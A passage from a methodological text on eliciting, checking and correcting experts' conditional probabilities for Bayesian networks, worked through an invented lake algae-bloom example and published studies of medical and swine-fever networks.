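| Brain tumour, given metastatic cancer | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| Raised calcium, given metastatic cancer | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
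| Raised calcium, given no metastatic cancer | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.086 |

The third entry clearly deserves attention first. The first entry's slope is a quarter of the second's, but its effect is slightly larger because the expert is much less sure of it.

Many entries need no refinement. In ALARM, a network for monitoring patients, Coupé and colleagues found that only 3 of 571 entries could affect the probability of interest before any observations, and 54 could after they entered observations for a typical patient. In a network for a congenital heart defect, the numbers were 151 and 491 out of 807. The calculations are also manageable, since two runs of the network determine a straight line and three determine a curve.

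Coupé and colleagues had tried the procedure only in a preliminary experiment on the heart network. It also relies on the experts' own intervals, which may miss the right value when an expert makes a mistake. If the ecologist gave a range of 0.70 to 0.88 around the mistaken 0.80, its plausible effect on the overall bloom probability would be 0.09 × 0.18 = 0.016. The correct answer for warm water and high nutrients, with its range of 0.17 to 0.50, would have an effect of 0.020 and rank first. An analyst with enough spare rows should use both stepwise refinement, which finds influential and uncertain entries, and leave-one-out residuals, which find entries that conflict with the rest.

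### What the pattern of misfit suggests

Before setting any assessments aside, the analyst should check whether the ones that do not fit have something in common. If the analyst had fitted a noisy-OR model for the lake to the four rows with at most one condition, the log-odds residuals in the other four rows would be as follows.

| Conditions that hold | Ecologist | Noisy-OR | Residual from noisy-OR | Residual from additive log-odds |
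|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and N | 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| W and S | 0.15 | 0.108 | 0.38 | −0.24 |
| N and S | 0.80 | 0.128 | 3.31 | 2.64 |
| W, N and S | 0.50 | 0.181 | 1.51 | −0.20 |

Noisy-OR's predictions are too low in all four cases. No single wrong input could explain this, because changing the answer for W, N or S would leave one of the four predictions unchanged, and even a leak of zero would raise them only to 0.172, 0.126, 0.145 and 0.213. The problem is probably the rule, which does not allow the conditions to reinforce each other. An analyst who followed the procedure mechanically would set aside one good answer after another. Switching to additive log-odds removes three of the four misfits and leaves the one caused by the faulty answer.

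A single misfit can also be intentional, as in the coma network. Its table gives a probability of coma of 0.80 if the patient has a brain tumour, raised calcium or both, and 0.05 otherwise. Noisy-OR would give 0.96 for both together, but Coupé and colleagues explain that once one cause is present, the other has no further influence. The 0.80 for both is therefore intended, and replacing it with 0.96 would introduce an error.

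Other patterns point to other causes.

| Where the misfits are | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One row | a slip, a misread question or a real exception | that row, with the expert |
| Most rows, in the same direction | the wrong rule | another rule |
| Rows that share a state of one parent | an unclear definition, or a parent that changes the effect of others | the definition, then a rule with an interaction |
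| Answers from one session | a change in the expert's standards, or tiredness | repeated questions from both sessions |
| Answers from one expert | a different view or different information | that expert's reasons |

Some of these patterns show up only if the analyst planned for them. Suppose the ecologist assesses the four rows with moving water on Monday and the four with still water on Tuesday, and gives log-odds 0.8 higher on Tuesday for no good reason. With the additive rule, the estimated effect of still water would include the whole shift, and the residuals would not change. If the analyst instead asks about none, WN, WS and NS on Monday and the other four on Tuesday, the shift adds 0.4 to every Tuesday residual and subtracts 0.4 from every Monday one. The analyst can detect such a shift by mixing the rows between sessions and recording the order of the questions.

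The analyst should be careful about fitting one rule to the answers of several experts. If one expert considers blooms more likely than the others do, many of that expert's answers will have positive residuals, and removing them one at a time would gradually delete a dissenting opinion.

### When to stop

No threshold suits every table, but She and Owen mention 2.5 as a reasonable cut-off for a leave-one-out residual divided by its estimated standard error. In the lake example, this ratio is 27.6 for the row with high nutrients and still water, and at most 1.1 for the other rows. The 27.6 is so high partly because the invented ecologist's other answers follow the rule unusually closely.

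In a table this small, however, a cut-off of 2.5 is a weak test. Leaving out one row leaves only three spare rows for estimating the error. If all the answers were sound and their errors followed a normal distribution, each row would have about a 9% chance of exceeding 2.5, giving an average of 0.7 false alarms per table. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would require a cut-off of about 6.9. In an 81-row table with nine parameters, a cut-off of 2.5 would produce about one false alarm on average.

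A fixed cut-off for sensitivity has similar problems. Van der Gaag and Renooij's limit of 1 is useful for curves, but the slope of an overall probability cannot exceed 1. By that standard, no entry in the lake's table would matter for the overall probability of a bloom.

Repeated questions provide a better scale. With a leverage of 0.5, ordinary imprecision makes a leave-one-out residual about as large, on average, as the difference between two answers to the same question. In the earlier example, that difference was 0.38. The analyst could write down the following rule before the first fit:

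- Set aside one row at a time, and refit after each.
- Consider only rows whose leave-one-out residual is more than three times the typical difference between repeated answers, here 1.14.
- Consider only rows whose replacement would change the overall probability of a bloom by at least 0.01.
- Set aside no more than two of the eight rows. If more seem wrong, reconsider the filling rule.

Five rows exceed 1.14 in the first round, and the row for high nutrients and still water comes first. In the second round no row comes close, so the analyst stops. The factor of three, the 0.01 and the limit of two are judgments, and another analyst could reasonably choose other values. Writing them down beforehand prevents the analyst from choosing them to get a preferred result. If the rule fills in rows that the expert never assessed, the third condition should also count the effect on those rows, because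 a faulty answer may matter little in its own row but distort many of the filled-in ones.

### Reporting both fits

This procedure can make the model look more accurate than it is, because removing the row that fits worst always improves the fit, whether or not the answer was wrong. In the lake's table, it reduces the sum of squared residuals by at least a quarter even if the only errors in the answers are random. An analyst who set aside four rows could often make the rule match the other four perfectly. The removed answers may also be the most informative, since an expert is most useful where the lake does something a simple formula would miss.

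The analyst should report the results with and without the assessment that was set aside, along with the misfit of the excluded row.

| | Rule fitted to all eight rows | Rule fitted without high nutrients and still water |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's probability for that row | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Average size of residual, fitted rows only | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Average size of residual, all eight rows | 0.53 | 0.37 |
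| Overall probability of a bloom from the rule's table | 0.171 | 0.123 |

The improvement looks much greater in the second line than in the third, which still counts the conflict with the ecologist's 0.80. The last line is stronger evidence because neither fit used the ecologist's separate judgment that the lake has a bloom in 12% of summers, and setting the row aside brings the network close to that figure. In this table the sum of squared residuals also falls by 99.6%, far more than the quarter that any removal would guarantee.

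An alternative is to keep every answer and treat the inconsistencies as noise. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) describes methods in which the analyst starts with a probability distribution for what the expert believes and updates it with the expert's answers, allowing for random error in each. The analyst doesn't have to decide which rows to remove, but the result depends on the assumed errors. If the errors are normal with the same spread in every row, and the analyst starts with no strong expectations, the best estimate is the same as the least-squares fit, and the 0.80 again distorts the rows around it. If the model allows for occasional large errors, the result is more like a robust fit.

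Elicitator shows the expert how well the fitted regression matches their individual answers, and the expert either revises the answers or accepts the model. But an expert who sees the rule's 0.21 beside their own 0.80 may simply adopt the 0.21.

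## Examining a set-aside assessment with the expert

The analyst has set aside the ecologist's 0.80 for high nutrients and still water because the other seven rows predict 0.21. The right response depends on the cause of the gap, which the analyst can't tell from its size alone. If the ecologist made a slip, the analyst should correct the entry. If the ecologist knows something about the lake that the filling rule cannot express, replacing the 0.80 would discard one of the most useful numbers in the table.

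### Possible causes

| Possible cause | Question for the expert | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A slip, such as giving the probability of no bloom | In how many of 20 such summers would the lake have no bloom? | correct the entry |
| A misread condition | What kind of summer did you picture? | elicit the row again |
| A case the expert does not know | Have you seen a summer like this, or one close to it? | widen the uncertainty, or leave the answer out and record why |
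| A missing parent | What else would you want to know before answering? | change the network's structure |
| A real interaction | What happens in the lake in such a summer? Does it also happen under other conditions? | keep the row as an exception, or change the rule |

An assessment that does not fit can have several causes at once. In a study of swine fever, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (*Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts*, 2012) suspected that vets in one country had given complements (1 − p instead of p) after a loose translation, but the vets had also said that the disease did not exist there.

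Software causes some of the slips and misreadings. Wang and Druzdzel describe a program that showed only two of a variable's three parents until the user scrolled down. Another displayed one row at a time, and the user had to select each combination of parent states, so it was easy to leave some rows blank. When an expert changes one probability in a row, many programs also rescale the others, which can overwrite numbers the expert had already accepted. The analyst should therefore check the original answer sheet, notes or recording before going back to the expert.

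Arithmetic can also narrow down the causes. If the ecologist had overlooked the temperature, the answer would have covered all still, nutrient-rich summers. Given 0.21 for the cool ones and 0.50 for the warm ones, it would have been about 0.33, not 0.80. No other row has a probability near 0.80, so the ecologist probably did not answer for a neighbouring row. The most likely explanation is that the ecologist gave the complement, because the complement of 0.80 is 0.20, almost exactly the predicted 0.21. The analyst still has to ask, since a real exception could also have a probability of 0.80.

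Complements are easiest to spot in rows with extreme probabilities. Swapping p and 1 − p reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the error is twice the size of the correct log-odds. The error is 7.8 when the correct probability is 0.02, 2.8 when it is 0.20 and zero when it is 0.50. With the limit of 1.14 from the earlier stopping rule, the analyst would miss most complements in rows whose correct probability is between about 0.36 and 0.64.

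### Asking again without leading the expert

The analyst should ask about the row again without revealing the rule's value, the size of the misfit or which answer is in doubt. If the analyst asks "Are you sure about the 0.80?", the ecologist can tell that something is wrong with that number. If the analyst says "The model gives 0.21", the ecologist also has a replacement and may adopt it.

It helps to mix the suspect row with a few others and to ask on another day. If possible, a colleague who does not know which row is suspect should ask the questions. As with any repeated question, the analyst should ask about the opposite outcome:

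> One summer, this lake has high nutrients and still water, but the water is not warm. You know nothing else about the summer. Please describe the summer you are picturing. Out of 20 summers like this, in how many would the lake have no bloom?

The description comes first because it can reveal a misread condition before the ecologist has a number to defend. The reminder that nothing else is known helps because an expert may assume a default value for a variable that the question does not mention. Van der Gaag and colleagues had trained their Dutch expert to treat such variables as unknown, but they suspected that some of the other vets had assumed defaults.

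Suppose the analyst asks this about three rows: high nutrients alone, high nutrients with still water, and all three conditions together. The ecologist answers 18, 16 and 10. The 18 and the 10 agree with the earlier bloom probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50. The 16 gives a bloom probability of 0.20, but the ecologist previously said 0.80.

The analyst now shows the ecologist both answers for that row, still withholding the rule's value, and asks what each one referred to. The ecologist sees that the 0.80 was the chance of no bloom. The analyst corrects the entry to 0.20, keeps the original on record with the reason for the change, and reads the other seven entries back as full sentences to check for the same mistake.

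The analyst should decide in advance how many times to repeat a question, because asking until the answer fits the rule will eventually produce one that does.

### The corrected bloom table

Changing this one entry resolves all the conflicts that the earlier checks found.

| | With 0.80 | With 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest residual when the additive rule is fitted to all eight rows | 1.37 | 0.07 |
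| Pairs of rows that violate the agreed ordering | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Probability of a bloom with high nutrients and still water, temperature unknown | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Probability that the water was warm, given a bloom | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Overall probability of a bloom | 0.176 | 0.122 |
| Ecologist's holistic judgment | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Real answers would rarely follow a rule this closely. As before, the match with the separate holistic judgment is better evidence than the small residuals. If the lake's managers act whenever the overall probability of a bloom is above 0.15, the uncorrected slip would have made them act when the ecologist's real beliefs did not justify it.

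### If the ecologist had defended the 0.80

Suppose instead that the ecologist had answered "4 out of 20", confirming the 0.80, and had explained that the lake has a second kind of alga, which thrives in cool, still, nutrient-rich water and dies back when the water warms. The row would then be a real exception, and the ecologist would have to withdraw the claim that warmth never makes a bloom less likely.

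The simplest response is to keep 0.80 in the table and fit the rule to the other seven rows. The odds of a bloom in the exception row are then about 15 times what the rule predicts. In a larger table, the analyst would also have to ask whether the exception applies to similar rows that the expert never assessed, because the rule would otherwise fill them in as if the second alga did not exist.

An exception row no longer has a residual that could reveal an error, so the analyst needs another way to test the explanation. An expert who has to justify a number can often find a plausible reason for it, so a mechanism is more convincing if the expert also accepts its other consequences. Here, the ecologist would have to accept that more than half of all blooms occur in summers when the water is not warm. The network's overall probability would also remain 0.176, so the ecologist would have to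 revise either the 0.12 or the frequencies of the conditions, for example by making high nutrients half as common.

The analyst could also change the structure and give each kind of alga its own variable. Suppose the usual algae bloom with probability 0.20 in cool, still, nutrient-rich summers, and the second alga blooms independently with probability q. The probability of any bloom is then

1 − (1 − 0.20)(1 − q) = 0.80,

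which gives q = 0.75. The analyst can ask the ecologist whether the second alga really blooms in three out of four such summers. If it reaches the lake only in some years, its presence is a missing parent, and adding it to the original table would double the number of rows from 8 to 16.

If still water instead helped algae use nutrients at any temperature, the analyst could add a joint effect of nutrients and still water to the additive rule. However, the lake's residuals do not show the pattern that such an effect would leave.

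### When the expert does not know

The ecologist might also say that the lake has never had a cool summer with still, nutrient-rich water, and that the 0.80 was a guess. Asking for a better number would only produce another guess. If the ecologist still accepts the original ordering, the probability for those conditions must be between 0.10 and 0.50, which puts the overall probability of a bloom between 0.113 and 0.149. That whole range is below the managers' threshold of 0.15, so they do not need a more precise answer for this decision.

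If the ecologist withdraws the answer, the network still needs a number for the row. The analyst can use the rule's 0.21 but should mark it as the rule's value, so that no one later mistakes it for the ecologist's judgment. Whatever the outcome, the record should include the original answer, the repeated one, the cause if known, and who decided what to do.

### The headache network

The best-documented attempt to confront an expert with inconsistent probabilities went badly. Monti and Carenini built their headache network, which covered migraine, cluster headache and tension headache, for a program that chooses which questions to ask a patient. At first the expert chose one of six adjacent intervals between "impossible" and "certain" for each probability, and the researchers used its midpoint. After trying the system on five patient cases, they wanted to understand how the network's accuracy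 affected the program's choice of questions.

They therefore varied each probability from 0 to 1 to see whether the most likely diagnosis changed. For a patient with fatigue, no change to the probability of fatigue given cluster headache could alter the diagnosis. The probability of fatigue given tension headache, originally 0.2, would have had to exceed 0.5 to alter it. But for a patient with rocking, even a tiny change in the probability of rocking given migraine could change the diagnosis.

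This analysis identified 32 nodes with highly sensitive probabilities, but Monti and Carenini reassessed only the 12 that had two states. The diagnosis in these cases always switched between migraine and tension headache, so they needed two probabilities for each node, 24 in total.

In a session of about 90 minutes, the expert reassessed these probabilities mainly with equivalent lotteries, in which the better prize was a trip to Hawaii and the worse was a glass of beer. He disliked a method based on bets because he already had a probability in mind and would have had to convert it into money. He sometimes gave a number without needing the lottery, but the researchers thought the lotteries made him consider his answers carefully.

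A second session of similar length used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, Thomas Saaty's method for comparing preferences. The expert compared every pair of the 12 findings and rated how much more likely one was than the other, from 1 (equally likely) to 9 (absolutely more likely). This took 12 × 11/2 = 66 comparisons for migraine and another 66 for tension headache.

If the expert says that finding i is mᵢⱼ times as likely as finding j, the method looks for relative likelihoods p that satisfy

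pᵢ = (1/λ) × Σ mᵢⱼ pⱼ

for every finding. Mathematically, p is the matrix's main eigenvector and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. With n findings and perfectly consistent answers, λ_max equals n, and any inconsistency makes it larger. The consistency index (CI) and consistency ratio (CR) are

CI = (λ_max − n)/(n − 1) and CR = CI/RI,

where the random index (RI) is the average CI of matrices filled with random comparisons. The usual threshold, which comes from Saaty, treats a ratio of 0.10 or less as acceptable.

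This threshold is lenient because comparison with random answers sets a low standard. Suppose an expert says that A is twice as likely as B and that B is twice as likely as C, but that A is only twice as likely as C. The first two answers imply that A is four times as likely as C, so the third is off by a factor of two. The largest eigenvalue is 3.054 and the index is 0.027. Dividing the index by Saaty's random index of 0.58 for three items gives a ratio of about 0.05, well within the limit.

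The headache expert's ratios were 0.05 for tension headache and 0.06 for migraine, so both tables passed the 0.10 threshold. Yet Monti and Carenini found inconsistencies in nearly every column of the tension headache table. They had arranged the findings from least to most likely, so the numbers in each column should never have decreased from top to bottom, but many did. They concluded that probability elicitation may need a lower threshold.

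Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they took the order of the findings from the lottery answers. If the comparisons had been perfectly consistent but had ranked the findings differently from the lotteries, the ratio would have been zero and the columns would still have been out of order. Some of the visible inconsistency may therefore come from disagreement between the two methods, which the ratio does not measure.

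Some of the lottery answers also fell outside the expert's original intervals. When the researchers showed him a diagram of the conflicts, he could not say which set of answers was better. For each probability outside its interval, he chose the midpoint between the lottery answer and the nearest end of the interval. For an interval of 0.20 to 0.40 and a lottery answer of 0.60, for instance, he would have chosen 0.50.

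The expert had warned from the start that it was very hard to give sensible numbers in this field and that refining his intervals might not improve them. Monti and Carenini suggest other explanations. The expert had originally judged each finding for all three diseases together, and often gave migraine and tension headache almost the same intervals. He could also easily have placed a probability near the end of one interval in the neighbouring one.

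They conclude that confronting the expert after the whole elicitation was ineffective, and propose raising inconsistencies as soon as they arise. They did not test this proposal, and their study had only one expert, who was available for four fairly short sessions. Still, the study shows why an analyst should ask for reasons before asking for a revised number. Averaging the two numbers would have been a particularly bad way to settle the lake's conflict, because the average of a probability and its complement is 0.50 whatever the right answer is.

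### Automatic repair

Instead of going back to the expert, an analyst can have a computer find the coherent set of probabilities closest to the expert's answers. Lindley and colleagues do this with least squares. If the expert's answers are qᵢ, the computer chooses values πᵢ that minimize

Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − πᵢ)²

while obeying the laws of probability. The weights wᵢ are larger for answers that are more reliable. In one example, a man gave probabilities for five causes of death that added up to only 0.83. With equal weights, each one rises by 0.17/5 = 0.034. His probability of an unnatural death therefore goes from 0.08 to 0.114, an increase of more than 40%. If the computer minimizes differences in log-odds instead, it rises by only about 0.01, and the probabilities closer to one half change more.

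The method can also reconcile a direct judgment with one calculated from other answers. Suppose someone gives a major energy crisis a probability of 0.70, but says the probability is 0.50 if effective new solar technology appears and 0.80 if it does not, and considers both equally likely. The calculated probability is 0.65. Lindley and colleagues get a reconciled value of 0.67 by least squares, using either probabilities or log-odds. If the errors in the answers are independent, this value has three times the precision (a third of the variance) of the direct answer. But people tend to consider the same factors in related judgments, so the errors may be correlated. With correlations of 0.5, the reconciled value has only 1.5 times the precision of the direct answer.

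This approach assumes that the expert has coherent beliefs which the elicitation distorted. Lindley and colleagues also describe an "external" approach, in which an observer treats the expert's answers as evidence about the world. If an expert gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its complement 0.3, the first approach gives about 0.65. In their example of the external approach, the observer arrives at 0.77, because such answers would be more likely if the event were true. The observer has to judge how good the expert is at assessing probabilities, which Lindley and colleagues acknowledge can be very difficult. They accept that analysts could often just ask people to resolve their own inconsistencies, but argue that a formal model shows what information is needed to do so rationally.

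Other methods measure closeness differently. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests minimizing a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that with such measures, the result can depend on the direction of the comparison. The choice of measure can matter a great deal in a CPT. If a row contains 0.60, 0.55 and 0.02, dividing by the total of 1.17 gives 0.51, 0.47 and 0.02. Unweighted least squares gives 0.525, 0.475 and 0, so the network would assign zero probability to an outcome that the expert considered unlikely but possible.

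### What repair gains

The theoretical case for repair is strong. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty whatever happens. This holds for every proper scoring rule the paper considers, where a proper rule is one that rewards people for stating their real beliefs. For a forecast of 0.6 for an event and 0.3 for its complement, the total squared error is 0.25 if the event happens and 0.85 if it does not. Changing the forecast to 0.65 and 0.35 reduces the total by 0.005 in both cases, to 0.245 and 0.845. However, an individual probability can become less accurate. If the event happens, 0.35 is a worse forecast for the complement than 0.3.

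Experiments have found larger gains. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts the characteristics of a detainee and of four tribes, and asked how likely the detainee was to belong to each tribe. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.54 and 1.77 in two groups of analysts. A computer replaced each analyst's answers with the nearest coherent set. For example, it would change 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. These adjustments reduced the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

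However, the same repair reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by a similar proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. Dividing each analyst's answers by their total gave an error of 0.13, slightly better than the nearest coherent set. The correct probabilities in the task were 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31, so answering 0.25 for every tribe would have given an error of 0.135. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting an inflated total, not from better knowledge of which tribe was more likely.

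*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports another experiment, in which making judgments coherent always improved their accuracy, both for forecasts and for events with known distributions. The participants were still overconfident, though.

### What repair conceals

Automatic repair would not have found the lake's faulty entry. The eight rows are coherent by themselves, so there is nothing to repair until the analyst adds the holistic judgment. If the frequencies of the conditions are fixed and all nine answers have equal weight, least squares lowers each entry by 0.0486 times the share of summers that its row covers. The faulty entry falls from 0.80 to 0.796, while the correct entry for no conditions falls further, from 0.02 to 0.01, because its row covers more summers. The overall probability becomes 0.169, much closer to the network's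 faulty 0.176 than to the ecologist's 0.12.

Working in log-odds protects the small probabilities but still leaves the faulty entry at about 0.79. The analyst could give that entry a very low weight so that it absorbs almost the whole correction, but only by knowing which answer is wrong. Asking the ecologist how sure they are of each answer may not help, because people can be just as confident about a slip as about a correct answer. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* recommends replacing the normal distribution behind least squares with t-distributions when combining several people's estimates of a quantity. Their heavier tails allow for occasional large errors, but the analyst still cannot tell from one overall figure which of the eight rows contains the error.

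Repairing ranges has the same problem. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, consider an event C and two possible conditions, A and B. The ranges for C given A and C given B imply that the probability of C given at least one of A and B is between 0.07 and 0.52, but the stated range is 0.60 to 0.80.

| Probability of C | Stated range | Corrected range |
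|---|---|---|
| given A | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.41 |
| given B | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| given A or B or both | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.65 |

The correction moves all three ranges, even though a single mistake could have caused the conflict. Capotorti and colleagues let the analyst give some answers more weight, but the analyst must again know which ones to trust.

Repairing the numbers so that they agree removes the conflict that could have led the analyst to the mistake. Automatic repair is reasonable for rounding errors, or for small discrepancies when the expert is no longer available. If the conflict is large, the analyst should talk to the expert before repairing it. The analyst should always keep the original answers alongside the repaired ones.

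## Combining and comparing several experts

When several experts fill in the same table, the analyst can compare each answer with the other experts' answers and with a filling rule. Fitting the rule to each expert's answers separately is best, because the two comparisons together can suggest why an answer stands out.

| | Close to the other experts | Far from the other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the rule | nothing to examine | a different definition or different experience |
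| Does not fit the rule | the rule may miss an interaction | a slip, or something only this expert knows |

Suppose four more ecologists assess the lake's row for high nutrients and still water. Including the original ecologist's corrected 0.20, the five answers are 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.80. In log-odds, the 0.80 is 2.8 above the average of the other four. The ecologist who answered 0.80 may have given the complement, as the original ecologist did, or may know of a second kind of alga that the others have never seen.

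### Private estimates and discussion

The IDEA protocol gives a panel a chance to find out. Its name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. As Barons and colleagues describe it, the steps are:

1. The analyst recruits a diverse group of experts.
2. The experts clarify what the questions mean, and each privately gives a best estimate and a range.
3. The analyst shows everyone the answers without names.
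4. A facilitator leads a discussion in which the experts compare their readings of the questions, their reasons and their evidence.
5. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
6. The analyst combines the second estimates with a formula.

The private first round stops whoever speaks first from anchoring the others. The private second round lets experts revise or keep their estimates without the others watching. The combined best estimates go into the table, and the ranges show how uncertain the experts are.

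The Delphi method is older and keeps the experts apart throughout. *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment* (Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a Rand Corporation project of the early 1950s. Face-to-face groups had suffered from dominant personalities, a desire for approval and reluctance to abandon an opinion stated in public. To avoid these problems, a facilitator collects the experts' answers and reasons, shares them anonymously and asks for revised answers, usually over two or three rounds.

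Nicholson and colleagues used an online version to build a network about tuberculosis among migrants to Australia. Eight health experts took part, although fewer stayed for the probability questions. The modellers asked about only 18 of the 138 rows, mostly best, worst and average cases, and filled in most of the others by interpolation. The experts disagreed less in the second round on all but one question. For a young child with untreated latent tuberculosis, their answers varied widely in the first round but hardly at all in the second, although they had generally reported medium to high confidence.

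Some of the changes came from new information. When the panel discussed which arrows to draw, several experts explained that the blood test is less reliable in younger and older people. One colleague then changed their answer, and another kept theirs but became less confident.

In *Uncertainty about uncertainty within a stakeholder group*, a study of a water catchment in the Solomon Islands, Chan, McShane and Ross warn that experts on a specialised subject often share an education, an employer or a department. Agreement among them may therefore reflect their background more than certainty about the catchment. If they all made the same mistake in the first round, a second round cannot correct it.

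### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

In Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the analyst tests the experts before combining their answers. The analyst asks each expert "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. For the lake, one could be "What percentage of the region's monitored lakes had a bloom last summer?" For each question, the expert gives a median and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

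The analyst counts how many true values fall below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it. In the example below, each ecologist answered ten seed questions.

| | Below the range | Between the lower end and the median | Between the median and the upper end | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ecologist A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
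| Ecologist B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)),

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the observed share in each category, pᵢ is the expected share, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Ecologist B's ranges are much too narrow, since six of the ten true values fall outside them.

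Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can set it to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Narrow ranges do little to raise the weight of a poorly calibrated expert. Even if B's information score were twice A's, B would receive only about 0.5% of their combined weight.

The usefulness of the weights depends on whether the seed questions test the relevant knowledge. Ten questions about regional lakes may test general knowledge of blooms without showing who understands this lake. Each expert also usually keeps the same weight for every row, so a poorly calibrated ecologist who has seen the second alga would have little influence on the one row where that experience matters. Barons and colleagues calculated both equally weighted and performance-weighted versions of their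 food security table, but they tested how well a filling rule reproduced each version, not which version was closer to the truth.

### Pooling five answers

After the second round, the analyst needs one number for the table. The common formulas differ greatly in how much the dissenter's estimate affects this pooled number. The last column below shows the overall probability of a bloom in the lake if the analyst puts the pooled number into the original ecologist's corrected table.

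| Method | Pooled probability | Overall probability of a bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.32 | 0.132 |
| Mean of the log-odds, converted back | 0.30 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.122 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest answers | 0.21 | 0.123 |
| Weighted mean, 5% of the weight on the dissenter | 0.23 | 0.124 |
| Weighted mean, 50% of the weight on the dissenter | 0.50 | 0.149 |

With a threshold of 0.15, managers would not act on any of these, but they would act on the dissenter's own answer, which gives an overall probability of 0.176.

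The median would stay at 0.20 if the dissenter had said 0.30 or 0.99 instead of 0.80. This is useful if the 0.80 is a slip, but it also means that a well-founded 0.80 has no more influence than a 0.30. The mean responds to the size of the disagreement, but here it is 0.32, which none of the five ecologists believes. That would be a reasonable probability for a bet if the analyst thought each ecologist equally likely to be right, but it would still describe the lake poorly, because the true value is probably near 0.20 or near 0.80, depending on whether the second alga exists.

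Another drawback of medians and trimmed means is that the results for a row may not add up to 1 when the child has more than two states. In one row of the Solomon Islands network, the medians for high, adequate and inadequate water supply were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30. Rescaling would fix the total but change all three medians.

The result can also depend on when the analyst averages. *Combining opinions for use in Bayesian Networks* (Farr, Mengersen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five experts and two yes/no variables, where X is the parent of Y.

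| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Probability of Y if X holds | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Probability of Y if X does not hold | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Overall probability of Y | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Averaging the tables first gives Y a probability of 0.68 × 0.62 + 0.32 × 0.54 = 0.594, while running a separate network for each expert and averaging the conclusions gives 0.62. The results differ because the experts who consider X more likely also tend to think that it raises the probability of Y more. Averaging the conclusions preserves this connection, which averaging the tables loses, but it leaves the analyst with five networks to maintain.

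### When the dissenter may be right

The analyst cannot use a formula to determine whether the 0.80 is a mistake, but can look for other evidence. The dissenter's case is stronger if only the dissenter has worked on this lake, if the explanation has checkable consequences, or if the other four all learned about blooms from the same source. It is weaker if the dissenter cannot explain the number, or often disagrees with the others in the same direction on unrelated rows.

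A majority of experts can be wrong, as happened with the tuberculosis panel. The experts voted on whether the decision to do a blood test influences the test's result. Several pointed out that there can be no result without a test, but others thought the decision could not change what the blood would show. The majority vote left out the arrow from the decision to the result. The modellers put it back because the possible results included "no result", which some of the experts had probably overlooked.

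In the same study, two experts occasionally gave the exact opposite of the answer the modellers expected, and the modellers inverted these answers as obvious slips. The modellers may well have been right, but the same rule would change the lake's 0.80 to 0.20 even if the second alga were real. Under the Delphi method, the facilitator can ask the expert about such an answer without revealing the expert's name to the group.

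### Swine fever in six countries

The fullest comparison of experts' answers for a Bayesian network comes from the swine fever project. One Dutch expert had supplied all the network's probabilities, more than 1,100 of them, but the network was meant for use across the European Union. So between December 2006 and May 2007, van der Gaag and colleagues put some of the same questions to 38 pig experts and vets at meetings in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Poland. They wanted to know whether experts elsewhere would give similar answers, since the relation between a disease and its signs should not depend on the country. They did not plan to pool the answers.

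The experts read short descriptions of pigs and marked their answers on the oesophagus project's scale, which has both words and numbers. Each question had 30 to 32 usable numerical answers. The table lists six of the twelve questions. The first four are about tear marks in a pig in the early stages of swine fever, and the last two are about snivelling.

| Sign and condition | Dutch expert | Range of the other experts | Their mean | Mean in country C |
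|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks, no other infection | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Tear marks, respiratory infection | 0.66 | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Tear marks, intestinal infection | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Tear marks, both infections | 0.66 | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
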